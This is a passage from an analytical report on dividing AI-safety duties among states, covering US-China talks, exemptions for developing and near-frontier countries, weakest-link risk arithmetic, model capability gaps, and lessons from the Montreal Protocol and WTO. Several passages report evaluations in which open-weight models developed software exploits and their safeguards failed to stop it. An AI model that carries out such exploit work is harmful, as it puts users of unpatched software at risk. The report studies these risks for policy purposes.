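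The voluntary pledges of 2009 and 2010 are better evidence, because the governments that made them accepted some restraint. China and India offered to cut their emissions per unit of GDP. South Africa offered to keep its emissions well below their expected path, on condition that it received money and technology. None of the three promised to hold its total emissions at their current level, so the limits left room to grow. On the AI scale, the equivalent would be a ceiling above their present position. Poorer countries may therefore be readier to accept restraint than the containment charge suggests, provided it leaves them room to advance. However, these governments set their own limits, and a state trusts a limit it sets itself more than one a rival proposes.

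Survey experiments have tested how ordinary people judge such bargains. In *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design* (2013), Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve asked people in the United States, Britain, France and Germany to choose between pairs of imaginary climate agreements. They randomly varied each agreement's features, including its cost to households, how countries shared that cost, how many countries took part and the penalties for breaking the rules. Because the features varied independently, they could estimate how much each one changed support.

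People in those four countries preferred agreements that were cheaper, covered more countries, included a small penalty for missing a target and shared costs by a familiar principle of fairness. Voters there may therefore accept that their country should pay more than a poorer one. But they also wanted wide participation, which a treaty that exempts most countries from its limits would lack. The results favour giving all countries a common duty and dividing the costs unequally, rather than exempting some of them.

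In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2014), Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz used surveys in the United States and 25 other countries and found little support for cutting fossil fuel use only if other countries did the same. People were more willing to punish polluters in other ways, such as with economic sanctions or public shaming, especially when the polluters were violating a treaty.

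This offers some support for heavier duties on the leading state, since voters do not seem to insist that everyone move together. The comparison with AI is weak, though, because a country that cuts its emissions alone still reduces warming a little and does not give a rival a military advantage. A survey about AI would have to tell people that a rival might overtake their country while it held back, which could greatly reduce support. Governments can also insist more than the public does that other countries act too. The Senate voted 95 to 0 against a climate treaty without Chinese limits, although many American voters were willing to act first.

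### Whether the United States would accept heavier duties

At the end of 2026 the US government shows no sign of agreeing to a heavier duty than China's. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, President Trump replied that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins" (NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*). Someone who believes this will see a common ceiling as a defeat, because it lets the other side catch up.

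Trump repeated the point in Shenzhen in November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. He said his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. SI stands for superintelligence, the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. He also called it "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that people have to watch, so he accepts some caution while rejecting rules that others could impose on American companies.

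Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. If the lead is a safety measure, a treaty that stops only the leader makes the United States less safe from the start, even if it slows the most capable models. The argument has some force for today's cyberattacks, but it is weaker for the loss of control that Amodei fears, because a faster American developer does not make its own systems easier to contain. It is also hard to reconcile with any answer to the complaint about rank, since Bessent openly defends the ranking.

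American policy could change. Trump has two years left in office, and some members of Congress want much stricter limits. Yassamin Ansari, a House Democrat, called on Congress in November to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and to ban superintelligence. Her appeal set no conditions about China. But a formal treaty would need the support of two thirds of the Senate. Senators who would not accept unequal limits on emissions are unlikely to accept them on a technology that many of them connect with military power.

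A future US administration might find some heavier duties easier to accept. It could have American developers test their models first, pay for laboratories in poorer countries and open more of its companies' work to foreign evaluators. These duties would not let China catch up in capability, except perhaps through what the evaluators learned. They would answer the complaint about cost. They would also answer the complaint about exclusion if the United States shared control over the rules. They would do little about rank, the sharpest complaint of the Chinese commerce ministry and the Global Times.

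### The US-China AI dialogue

The two governments have begun to discuss AI risks directly, without dividing duties by rank or wealth. After Trump's state visit to China in May 2026, Guo said the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). American and Chinese teams discussed the subject in September alongside trade talks, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

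When Xi visited the White House later that month, the two sides announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except for the dialogue's name. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

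Describing the agenda on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping humans in command of the technology. They would also use the direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. These arrangements are reciprocal, and neither side would have to give up a lead or accept being behind.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no AI system should launch major military action by itself. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement, so it is hard to know exactly what either leader accepted. China's account was broader, with Xinhua reporting that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human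 control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

The rule on military decisions applies equally to both countries, and following it would not change which has the better models. The same is largely true of incident reports and shared testing methods. Perhaps that is why the governments could discuss them in the same week that Washington tightened its chip controls. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures against those controls, even as the Chinese account of the summit promised more cooperation on AI.

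The two presidents plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. If they extended the talks to a limit on training, they would have to decide where each country should stop, which the reporting and testing measures discussed so far do not require. Bessent has already said that he wants the American lead to continue.

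## Whether exemptions would become loopholes for near-frontier states

If the United States accepted a limit on training that did not apply to China, Chinese developers could train past the point where American developers had stopped. An exemption for Malawi would not have this effect, because nobody there trains frontier models. The risk an exemption creates therefore depends on what the exempt state can build. It also depends on whether states' precautions add up, as emission cuts do, or whether the least careful state determines how well everyone is protected.

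### Additive and weakest-link problems

A public good, such as a stable climate, benefits everyone, including those who do not contribute to it. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount available was the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) described two other possibilities. Under the weakest-link rule, the amount available is the smallest contribution anyone makes, and under the best-shot rule, it is the largest.

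Suppose three countries contribute 10, 6 and 2 units. The benefit is 18 if contributions add up, 2 under the weakest-link rule and 10 under the best-shot rule. If the third country is exempted and contributes nothing, the benefit becomes 16, 0 and 10 respectively. The exemption removes a ninth of the benefit when contributions add up, all of it under the weakest-link rule and none of it under the best-shot rule.

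The economist Scott Barrett applied these rules to international problems in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Cutting emissions is additive, because a tonne has the same effect wherever it comes from. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link problem, because it fails if the disease survives in even one country. Controlling antibiotic resistance is another, because careless prescribing in one country can produce resistant germs that travellers carry everywhere. A polio vaccine is a best-shot good, because one country can develop it and the rest can use it.

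Exempting a small emitter shrinks the total emissions cut roughly in proportion to that emitter's share. If the world aims to halve its emissions and a country with 1 per cent of them does nothing, the total cut is 49.5 per cent instead of 50, and the others can make up the difference by cutting slightly more. *Why Cooperate?* (Anomaly 2009), a review of Barrett's later book of the same name, gives Monaco and Montenegro as examples of countries that climate policy can do without, though polio eradication needs both.

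Work on AI safety includes all three kinds of problem. Research is often a best-shot good, because a published method for containing models would help every developer, whoever paid for it. Exempting poor states from paying for such research would do little harm. Preventing attackers from obtaining a dangerous model is much closer to a weakest-link problem.

Governments eradicated smallpox by helping poor countries rather than exempting them. The poor countries where the disease persisted paid two-thirds of the cost of eliminating it within their borders. By Barrett's figures, outside help totaled about $98 million, while the industrial countries gained about $350 million a year, mostly because they could stop vaccinating.

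Countries also had more incentive to cooperate on eradicating smallpox than they would on stopping frontier AI development. The last country with smallpox had a strong reason to eliminate it, since it could then stop vaccinating too, whereas the last state developing frontier AI would have a strong reason to continue, because it could take the lead.

### The risk when one of two states is exempt

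A hypothetical example shows how much an exemption could raise the risk of an AI catastrophe. Suppose two states each have a 5 per cent chance of causing one in any given year if their developers work without limits, and a 1 per cent chance if they observe the limits. If the two risks are independent and one state is exempt, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe that year is 0.99 × 0.95, or 0.9405, which leaves a 5.95 per cent chance of catastrophe. If both states observed the limits, the chance would be 1.99 per cent.

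The last column of the table assumes instead that only the less careful state matters, so the combined risk equals the higher of the two states' risks.

| Arrangement | Independent risks | Only the less careful state matters |
|---|---|---|
| Both states observe the limits | 1.99% | 1% |
| One state is exempt | 5.95% | 5% |
| One is exempt and slows down, so its risk falls to 3% | 3.97% | 3% |
| One is exempt and speeds up, so its risk rises to 10% | 10.90% | 10% |
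| Neither state observes limits | 9.75% | 5% |

If the two states' risks are independent, exempting one state triples the yearly risk compared with limiting both. At these rates, the chance of a catastrophe over ten years would be 18 per cent with both states under limits, 46 per cent with one exempt and 64 per cent with no limits.

But limits on one state still achieve almost half of what limits on both would. On this assumption, the two states' risks very nearly add up, as emissions do. The exemption loses so much of the benefit because there are only two dangerous states and it covers one of them. A climate treaty that exempted a country with half the world's emissions would have the same problem.

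The result gets worse if the exempt state speeds up, perhaps because it sees a chance to come first or because investors and researchers move there to avoid the limits. If its own risk rose above about 8.8 per cent, the world would be in more danger with the treaty than without it. The exempt state could also slow down, for instance because it had fewer American models to copy, and the exemption would then do about half as much harm.

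If the risk depends only on the less careful state, restraint by the other achieves nothing. That assumption fits deliberate misuse better than accidents. Someone planning a cyberattack can choose the capable model that is least likely to refuse, so safeguards on other models make little difference. An accident can start with any developer, so each developer that takes more care removes some of the risk.

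Many problems lie between these extremes. *Introductions of Invasive Species* (Burnett, 2006) models prevention as a "weaker link" problem, in which effort above the lowest level still helps, but less and less the further above it goes. Misuse of AI is probably similar. Some attackers will not know which model has the weakest safeguards or will lack the hardware to run it, so safeguards on other models will still stop some of them.

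### China's double status

China calls itself a developing country but has several of the world's most capable AI developers. A treaty that gave lighter duties to all developing countries would put China in the same category as Malawi. If the treaty allowed self-designation, where states declare themselves developing countries, China could claim those lighter duties without anyone else's agreement.

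The best recent measurements of how far China is behind concern open-weight models, the strongest of which are Chinese. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the research group's comparisons of these models with the best closed models, which developers keep on their own computers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, made a similar comparison of cyberattack skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The table's mid-2026 cyberattack result is from AISI, and its other figures are from Epoch AI.

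| What the tests measured | Published | Gap between open-weight and closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| General capability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber skills | mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cyber skills | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These gaps are a reasonable stand-in for the gap between China and the United States. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026 by the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, available only through an online service, scored 149.1. So among released models, China's open-weight developers were not behind its closed ones. Both countries' developers may have stronger models that outsiders cannot test.

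It is hard to say whether the gap is closing. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months on cyber skills through most of 2025, so its series shows the open models catching up. Epoch AI's average gap for general capability rose from about three months to four. The two organisations use different tests, so the later cyber figure of 6 to 7 months does not prove that the gap has widened again.

A gap of a few months can also be a large difference in capability. Epoch AI's four-month gap corresponds to 8 points on its index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, released more than eight months later. The index is imprecise, and the margins of error for Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 overlap.

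AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later jointly tested Moonshot's newer Kimi K3. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 did better than any earlier open-weight model on offensive cyber tasks but was well behind the leading American models. One test measured how far each model got towards a working attack using 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs website code, and Kimi K3 could not complete the hardest stages.

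These results suggest that China is between four and seven months behind, a range that includes ChinaTalk's estimate of six to seven months. The next table compares those gaps with pauses of different lengths, assuming that the leader makes no progress during the pause and the follower keeps advancing at the leader's previous pace.

| Length of the leader's pause | Follower 4 months behind at the start | Follower 7 months behind at the start |
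|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3.5 months behind | 6.5 months behind |
| 90 days | 1 month behind | 4 months behind |
| 6 months | 2 months ahead | 1 month behind |
| 12 months | 8 months ahead | 5 months ahead |

Even if China were exempt, the 14-day wait that Anthropic has been trying out would hardly affect whether the United States stays ahead. A single wait of 60 to 90 days, the length Amodei has proposed, would hardly affect it either, but his proposal would require a wait for each much more capable model. If every wait delayed the next generation by 90 days, a seven-month lead would disappear during the third wait. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very low, and the United States could not stay ahead of an exempt China for that long.

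### Continued development at home

The simplest way for a near-frontier state to use an exemption would be to let its developers keep training models. Chinese developers already have the staff, data centres and customers, and if China were exempt, they would not have to hide anything because the treaty would allow the training.

They may also need less computing power than the leader did. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Its estimate for GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, is about 11 times as high, at 6.6 × 10²⁵. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on the capability index and GPT-5 scored 150.0. Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 estimate speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different. Still, the comparison suggests that a follower with far fewer chips can come close to a level the leader reached only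 recently.

Part of the reason may be that followers can learn from the leader. This is also the strongest reply to the worry about continued development, since a pause would leave followers with fewer new models to copy. If their pace fell by half, a developer four months behind would need eight months to catch up, and one seven months behind would need 14. Only the first could overtake the leader during a one-year pause.

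This protects the leader only if it keeps its work to itself. If American companies paused training but kept selling access to their best existing models, Chinese developers could learn from those models until they caught up, and would have to make advances on their own only after that.

A government exempt from a treaty can still restrain its own developers. China already has national rules on generative AI, including safety assessments and labels for AI-generated content, according to the World Internet Conference report. It also expanded renewable energy without a binding limit on emissions. Chinese leaders have their own reasons to fear a system that nobody can control, so China would not necessarily act recklessly if it were exempt.

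But content rules do little to show whether a model can help with an attack. In the joint test of Kimi K3, the model's safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. A government can also relax a national rule on its own. A state that already intended to observe the limits would give up little by promising to do so in a treaty, although it might object to the inspections.

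### Training moved to exempt territory

Developers from countries with limits could also move their training to countries without them. Kyoto's targets pushed some emissions abroad in this way, though this carbon leakage explained only a small part of the growth in exempt countries' emissions.

There is no clear case yet of a company moving a frontier training run to escape a safety limit, because no binding limit on the size of such runs exists. The closest evidence comes from export controls. Chinese companies rent computing power in overseas data centres, and the American restrictions of November 2026 also cover those. Companies can use chips in another country without moving their staff, so they could easily avoid a rule that applied only to data centres on a state's own territory.

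Most poor countries could not host such a run at present. According to the World Internet Conference report, countries of the Global North have 75 per cent of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and Africa has less than 1 per cent. Relative to income per head, graphics processors cost 10 to 30 times as much in African countries as in developed ones. A company looking for an exempt country would probably choose one with more money and energy, such as Kuwait or the United Arab Emirates, which would both be exempt if an AI treaty copied the climate lists.

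The attraction of moving to an exempt state would depend on how long the limit lasted. A 90-day wait would hardly justify building a large data centre abroad, which takes much longer, but a company that already rented one there might move a training run within weeks. A permanent ceiling on training would make it worthwhile to build abroad, and perhaps to move the researchers and the head office too.

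Governments could close much of this loophole by applying the limit to companies as well as places. An American company would then need the same approval for a training run in Kuwait as for one in Texas. The rule would not help if the company became Kuwaiti, or if a Kuwaiti company hired its staff. The countries that supply advanced chips could also require buyers to observe the limits wherever they use the chips, but the Chinese government would see this as another export control.

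A similar problem arose under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Barrett explains that industrial countries needed to stop the production of ozone-depleting chemicals from moving to developing countries that stayed outside the agreement. The treaty restricted trade with countries that did not join, and from 1990 it also paid developing countries the agreed extra cost of complying. Together, these measures gave developing countries good reasons to take part.

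Trade restrictions of this kind work against states outside the treaty. An exempt state is inside the treaty and follows its rules, so the other members would have no grounds for punishing it when a foreign developer arrived. An exempt state could keep its lighter duty and still agree not to host developers avoiding limits elsewhere. Malawi would lose almost nothing by agreeing to this, since it has no such business now.

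### Release of open-weight models

A developer in an exempt state could also publish a model's weights, and people in every other country could download and run the model. Unlike a relocated training run, this needs no new data centre and no cooperation between the developer and the model's users. The developer may have good intentions, since open-weight models make collaboration easier, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes.

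Suppose an American company finds in January that its new model can carry out a serious cyberattack, and decides not to release it. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind, a Chinese developer could publish one with similar capabilities between May and August. American law could still punish people who used it for an attack, but no government could withdraw the copies, so the exempt state's release rule would in practice determine what attackers everywhere could get.

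In October 2026, Epoch AI reported an example involving GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. When developers fix a flaw in the Firefox browser, they may publish the corrected code before users receive the update. Someone who reads the correction can work out what the flaw was and attack people who still have the old version. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. The attacks would have needed only one click from the victim.

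This is far from a catastrophe, and browser makers can release updates sooner. But the method was cheap, and according to The Decoder, AISI warns that a shorter gap gives defenders less time to prepare.

Defenders can still do a lot in four to seven months. If the American company in the example shared its findings privately with software makers, they could fix many of the flaws before a similar model became public. Its restraint would then have both delayed and reduced the danger. This works much better for software than for biology, where nobody can quickly send out an update that protects people from a new virus.

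Ending the exemption would not fully close this route either. OpenAI and Google have published open-weight models too, and a treaty that limited training but not release would let every developer publish whatever it was allowed to train. The danger depends on what the model can do, so a duty to test before publishing would have to apply in both exempt and non-exempt countries.

Developing countries have the most to lose from a ban on open-weight models, because these models can reduce their dependence on foreign companies. A rule could protect this interest by exempting older and less capable models and requiring tests only for models that might give attackers new capabilities. Chinese companies would bear more of the testing burden than Malawian users, who would still get the models that passed.

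### The barrel effect

The World Internet Conference report calls for differentiated responsibilities, but its "barrel effect", in which the shortest stave sets the water level, is the same as the weakest-link rule. If China were the shortest stave, lengthening the American stave would not raise the water level. The comparison therefore supports the argument for giving China the same duties as the United States.

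The report's emergency measures are also hard to reconcile with exemptions. If a potential catastrophe came to light, countries would jointly suspend hazardous research, restrict the flow of money and technology, or halt a dangerous deployment. Suspending research would achieve little if a near-frontier state were exempt as a developing country and could continue the same work. The report also recommends that major economies recognise each other's test results, partly to prevent regulatory arbitrage, in which companies move their work to wherever the rules are weakest.

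Differentiation is compatible with a common safety minimum if it means that some states do more than the minimum. A leading state could pay for inspectors in other countries and test its models earlier, while every state with a capable developer met the same minimum. The two conflict if a state's level of development can lower that minimum. The report's proposal lists development level among its criteria and does not rule this out.

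The barrel image also exaggerates how much most countries' rules matter. A few countries' rules are very important, but most countries have no frontier developer, so a gap in their rules has no effect until somebody brings in a model or a training run.

### How much protection partial coverage gives

Exempting countries without frontier developers would reduce safety only slightly for now. An exemption would ruin a treaty only under the strict weakest-link rule, and only if the exempt state had something dangerous to restrain, although opponents of differentiation sometimes argue as if any exemption would do so.

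Limits on other states could still be worth having if a near-frontier state were exempt. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the leading state has four frontier developers and the exempt state has one, and that each developer's yearly risk of causing a catastrophe is 5 per cent without limits and 1 per cent with them. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is 22.6 per cent without limits, 8.7 per cent if only the leading state's developers observe them, and 4.9 per cent if all five do. Limiting only the leading state's developers therefore achieves nearly four-fifths of the possible reduction.

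China has more than one capable developer, so this example overstates the benefit of partial coverage. Epoch AI's index includes models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. With five developers under limits and four exempt, the partial treaty would achieve only about half of the possible reduction. That is still a large gain if the risks are independent and the exempt developers do not speed up.

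The risks from many small exemptions can also add up. Suppose 150 countries without frontier developers each had a yearly risk of 0.01 per cent, perhaps because a group there might misuse a downloaded model. Together they would raise the risk in the two-state example from 1.99 to about 3.4 per cent, even with both AI powers under limits. A limit on training would not reduce this added risk, because none of these countries trains frontier models. They would need basic duties that suit their situation, such as investigating attacks that start on their territory and reporting serious incidents, and many would need help to carry them out.

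## Rules that sort states by capability and over time

A limit on AI training could fail in its purpose if China were exempt, whereas an exemption for Malawi would do very little harm. A treaty with unequal obligations therefore needs a rule for distinguishing between such countries that still works when a country's developers catch up. The lists of countries in the 1992 climate treaty had no way of adjusting to such changes. Governments handled them better in the ozone treaty and worse in world trade.

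### Five ways to sort

The main sorting rules differ in who decides where a country belongs:

- With a fixed list, negotiators name the countries that owe the heavier duties, as they did at Kyoto. Once they have signed, each country usually controls its own place, because nobody can move it without its consent.
- With self-designation, a state declares itself a developing country and becomes entitled to lighter rules. The state controls its own classification, though others can put pressure on it.
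- With an income test, a country owes more once its average income passes a set line. Negotiators choose the line, and statisticians at a body such as the World Bank work out each year who has passed it.
- With a compute or capability threshold, the duty begins when a developer uses more than a set amount of computing to train a model, or when a model reaches a set score in tests. Whoever counts the computing or runs the tests controls the classification.
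- With a delayed start, every state ends up with the same duty, but some get extra years. The drafters control the dates, and they still need another rule to decide who may wait.

Income tests and thresholds graduate a state automatically when it passes the set level, whether or not it wants to move up. A delay also ends without a new negotiation, but on a date that doesn't depend on how much the state has developed.

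### The consumption test in the Montreal Protocol

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to phase out chemicals that destroy ozone, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. Under UNEP's *Article 5*, a developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person a year could delay compliance by ten years. Consumption here means production plus imports, minus exports.

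The 0.3 kilograms also served as a ceiling during the delay. When a country's own limits began, its starting level was its average consumption in 1995 to 1997 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower. A country could raise its starting level by using more in those three years, but only up to 0.3 kilograms per person.

A per-person ceiling can still allow a large total. With about 1.2 billion people in the mid-1990s, China could have consumed some 360,000 tonnes a year without exceeding the ceiling, though it used far less. Counting per person makes sense for refrigerators, which every household might want, but it would make little sense for frontier AI, because an uncontrolled model is just as dangerous in a country of 1.4 billion people as in one of 10 million.

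To get the delay, a country had to be "developing" as well as a low consumer, and the parties never defined "developing". They began with their own list of developing countries, which Ecolex's *Decision I/12E* (1989) reproduces. In 1991 they added Turkey, noting in UNEP's *Decision III/5* that the World Bank, the OECD and the UN Development Programme all classed it as developing. They also asked a working group to write criteria for future cases, but the group recommended judging each application separately, without criteria, as UNEP's *Decision IV/7* records. Turkey was thus a developing country under the ozone rules, while the 1992 climate convention listed it as industrialised.

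The parties could attach conditions to a country's move into the developing group. According to UNEP's *Decision IX/27*, South Africa joined that group in 1997 after promising not to return to chemicals it had already phased out, and not to ask for money to meet commitments that developed countries had taken on before then.

The consumption test left much less room for bargaining. In November 1993 the parties ruled that Cyprus, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates used too much per person to qualify for the delay. The same decision, UNEP's *Decision V/4*, let Malta and Bahrain qualify because their consumption was below the limit. The ozone treaty's graduation rule worked on rich countries that called themselves developing, whereas the Kyoto Protocol, adopted four years later, set no binding targets for any of the six.

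States could also return to the lighter schedule. All of the six except Cyprus later qualified again and count as developing countries under the protocol today. Because the test measured chemical use, a Gulf monarchy that reduced its use could qualify again however rich it was.

In 1994 the parties agreed, in UNEP's *Decision VI/5*, that the secretariat could give a country that reported no data developing status for two years. After that the country lost the status unless it had reported its data or asked the treaty's committees for help. Asking for help could extend the status by at most two more years. An AI treaty could similarly require a state that wanted lighter duties to report the size of its largest training runs, and end the lighter duties if the state didn't report.

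### The Multilateral Fund and the phase-out

Giving developing countries only a delay let the problem grow. By 1993, consumption in the developing countries covered by Article 5 had risen 54 per cent overall, according to UNEP's *Report of the 5th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. The head of UNEP called for bold decisions on giving them more help.

That help came through the Multilateral Fund, which the parties agreed in 1990 to set up. UNEP reported that the fund had provided over 3 billion dollars by 2014. Seven developing and seven developed countries run it, and if they have to vote, a decision needs a majority in each group. Donors therefore cannot set the terms alone, which partly answers the complaint about exclusion.

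Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol links developing countries' compliance to the money and technology they receive, much as the climate convention does, but it also lets a country notify the secretariat if it cannot comply because the help was inadequate. The other parties then decide what to do at their next meeting, and until they do, nobody may start a non-compliance case against that country. This safeguard is reasonable for refrigerants, but under the same rule in a treaty on frontier AI, a developer could finish a training run while its government waited for the meeting.

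Later rules set dated steps. In 2013, developing countries had to freeze their consumption of HCFCs, the chemicals that first replaced many CFCs, at the average of 2009 and 2010. They then had to cut it from that level by 10 per cent by 2015, 35 per cent by 2020 and 67.5 per cent by 2025. They must reach zero in 2030, apart from a small allowance mainly for servicing old equipment.

In 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol added HFCs, which do not harm ozone but warm the climate, and split the developing countries into two groups. China and most others had to freeze consumption in 2024, while ten countries, including India, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates, have until 2028. The later group also calculates its baseline from consumption in 2024 to 2026 instead of 2020 to 2022, which gives a country with a growing market a higher allowance. China accepted an earlier date than India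 in a treaty that still classes both as developing, which is a useful precedent for anyone who wants to treat them differently over AI.

Developing countries had to end almost all use of CFCs by 2010, and nearly all did. According to the encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol*, the ozone layer is projected to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over much of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. The sorting rule is only partly responsible for this success. It also helped that few companies made the chemicals, substitutes became available, and trade restrictions made it costly to stay outside the treaty. Compliance is still imperfect. In 2026, UNEP listed six developing countries whose data for the previous year, as reported so far, departed from their limits.

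### CFC-11 from eastern China

The most serious known breach came after the ten-year delay had ended. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Montzka and colleagues reported that CFC-11 emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent, since 2012. Old insulating foam made with CFC-11 leaks the gas for decades, but those leaks should have been slowly declining, so the researchers suspected new production.

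Rigby and colleagues then used air samples from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei (*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, 2019). The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. The Chinese authorities tightened inspections, and global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019.

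China had agreed in 1999 to close its CFC factories in return for $150 million from the fund. The payment helped shut the factories that officials knew about, but could not prevent new ones from opening. By the time of the breach, the ban covered every country, so the ten-year delay did not cause it. The breach shows how much any rule, equal or unequal, depends on inspection.

About six years passed between the start of the rise and its publication, even though any good laboratory could measure the evidence in the air. A training run releases no gas that would reveal it, so inspectors would have to find it through chip sales, electricity use, visits to data centres or people willing to talk. A follower four to seven months behind the leader could overtake it long before six years had passed.

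### Self-designation at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) gives developing countries "special and differential treatment". For example, they may get more time to introduce new rules or be allowed to pay their farmers larger subsidies. The WTO does not define a developing country. Members choose the label themselves, and about two-thirds have done so. The only exception is the group of least developed countries, for which the WTO uses the UN's list.

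Other members can object when a country claims a particular benefit, and they can bargain over its terms. When China joined the WTO in 2001, it agreed to cap some farm subsidies at 8.5 per cent of the value of production, between the 5 per cent allowed for developed countries and the 10 per cent for developing ones. So a country labelled as developing usually still has to negotiate its benefits.

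In 2019 the United States proposed ending the benefits in future WTO negotiations for any member that belonged to the OECD or was joining it, belonged to the G20, was classed as high-income by the World Bank, or accounted for at least 0.5 per cent of world goods trade. China and India, which would both have lost the benefits, opposed the proposal, and the WTO did not adopt it. But after American pressure, Brazil, Singapore and South Korea said the same year that they would not seek the benefits in future talks.

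China followed on 23 September 2025, when its premier, Li Qiang, announced in New York that it would not seek new special and differential treatment in current or future WTO negotiations. China kept the benefits it already had, and its officials stressed that it was still a developing country.

This separates a state's status from what it claims because of it. China could make a similar promise about frontier AI, accepting the full duty to test its models while remaining a developing country in climate talks and in the G77. The group would then not have to argue about where China belongs. But China made the trade concession only after nearly 24 years as a WTO member, the concession applies only to new agreements, and a later government could withdraw it, so a promise about AI would need to be in the treaty itself.

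Self-designation is less risky when a state cannot use it to escape the final duty. Under the WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement, which simplifies customs procedures, each developing country decides which measures to apply at once, which to apply at a later date it chooses, and which to apply once it has received help. Every member is supposed to apply all the measures eventually. Kenya could use a similar procedure to schedule its own AI incident reporting and inspections, provided no developer there was close to the frontier.

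### The European Union's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce the serious risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

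A developer whose model exceeds the threshold may argue that the model is less dangerous than presumed, and the Commission may designate a smaller model because of its abilities or its number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law.

The rule classifies models regardless of where their developers come from. A Kenyan company selling a model above the threshold in Europe would have the same duties as an American one, so the rule gives states no reason to argue about whether they count as developing countries. Its main gap is that it covers only models offered on the European market, so a developer that kept a powerful model for its own research could remain exempt.

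A treaty could make each government apply a similar rule to developers on its territory. The number of operations used in training is a convenient measure because developers can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can roughly check it from the number of chips and how long they ran. But better methods let developers achieve the same result with fewer operations.

### How a compute threshold erodes

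If the computing needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations has to drop to about 1.7 × 10²⁴ after one year and 2.8 × 10²³ after two to keep covering that capability. If regulators leave the threshold unchanged, developers can build an equally capable model without crossing it.

Estimates of the rate vary considerably. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied models published between 2012 and 2023 and found that the computing needed to predict text at a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the rate had reached about fourfold a year. A sixfold rate is therefore fast, though not far above the study's range.

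| Yearly fall in computing needed | Line after 1 year | Line after 2 years | Line after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2.8 times | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 × 10²³ |
| 4 times | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 × 10²³ | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |

Even at the slowest rate, the line falls by more than four-fifths in three years. Performance at predicting text is also only a stand-in for what regulators care about. The computing needed to help with a cyberattack, for example, could fall faster or more slowly.

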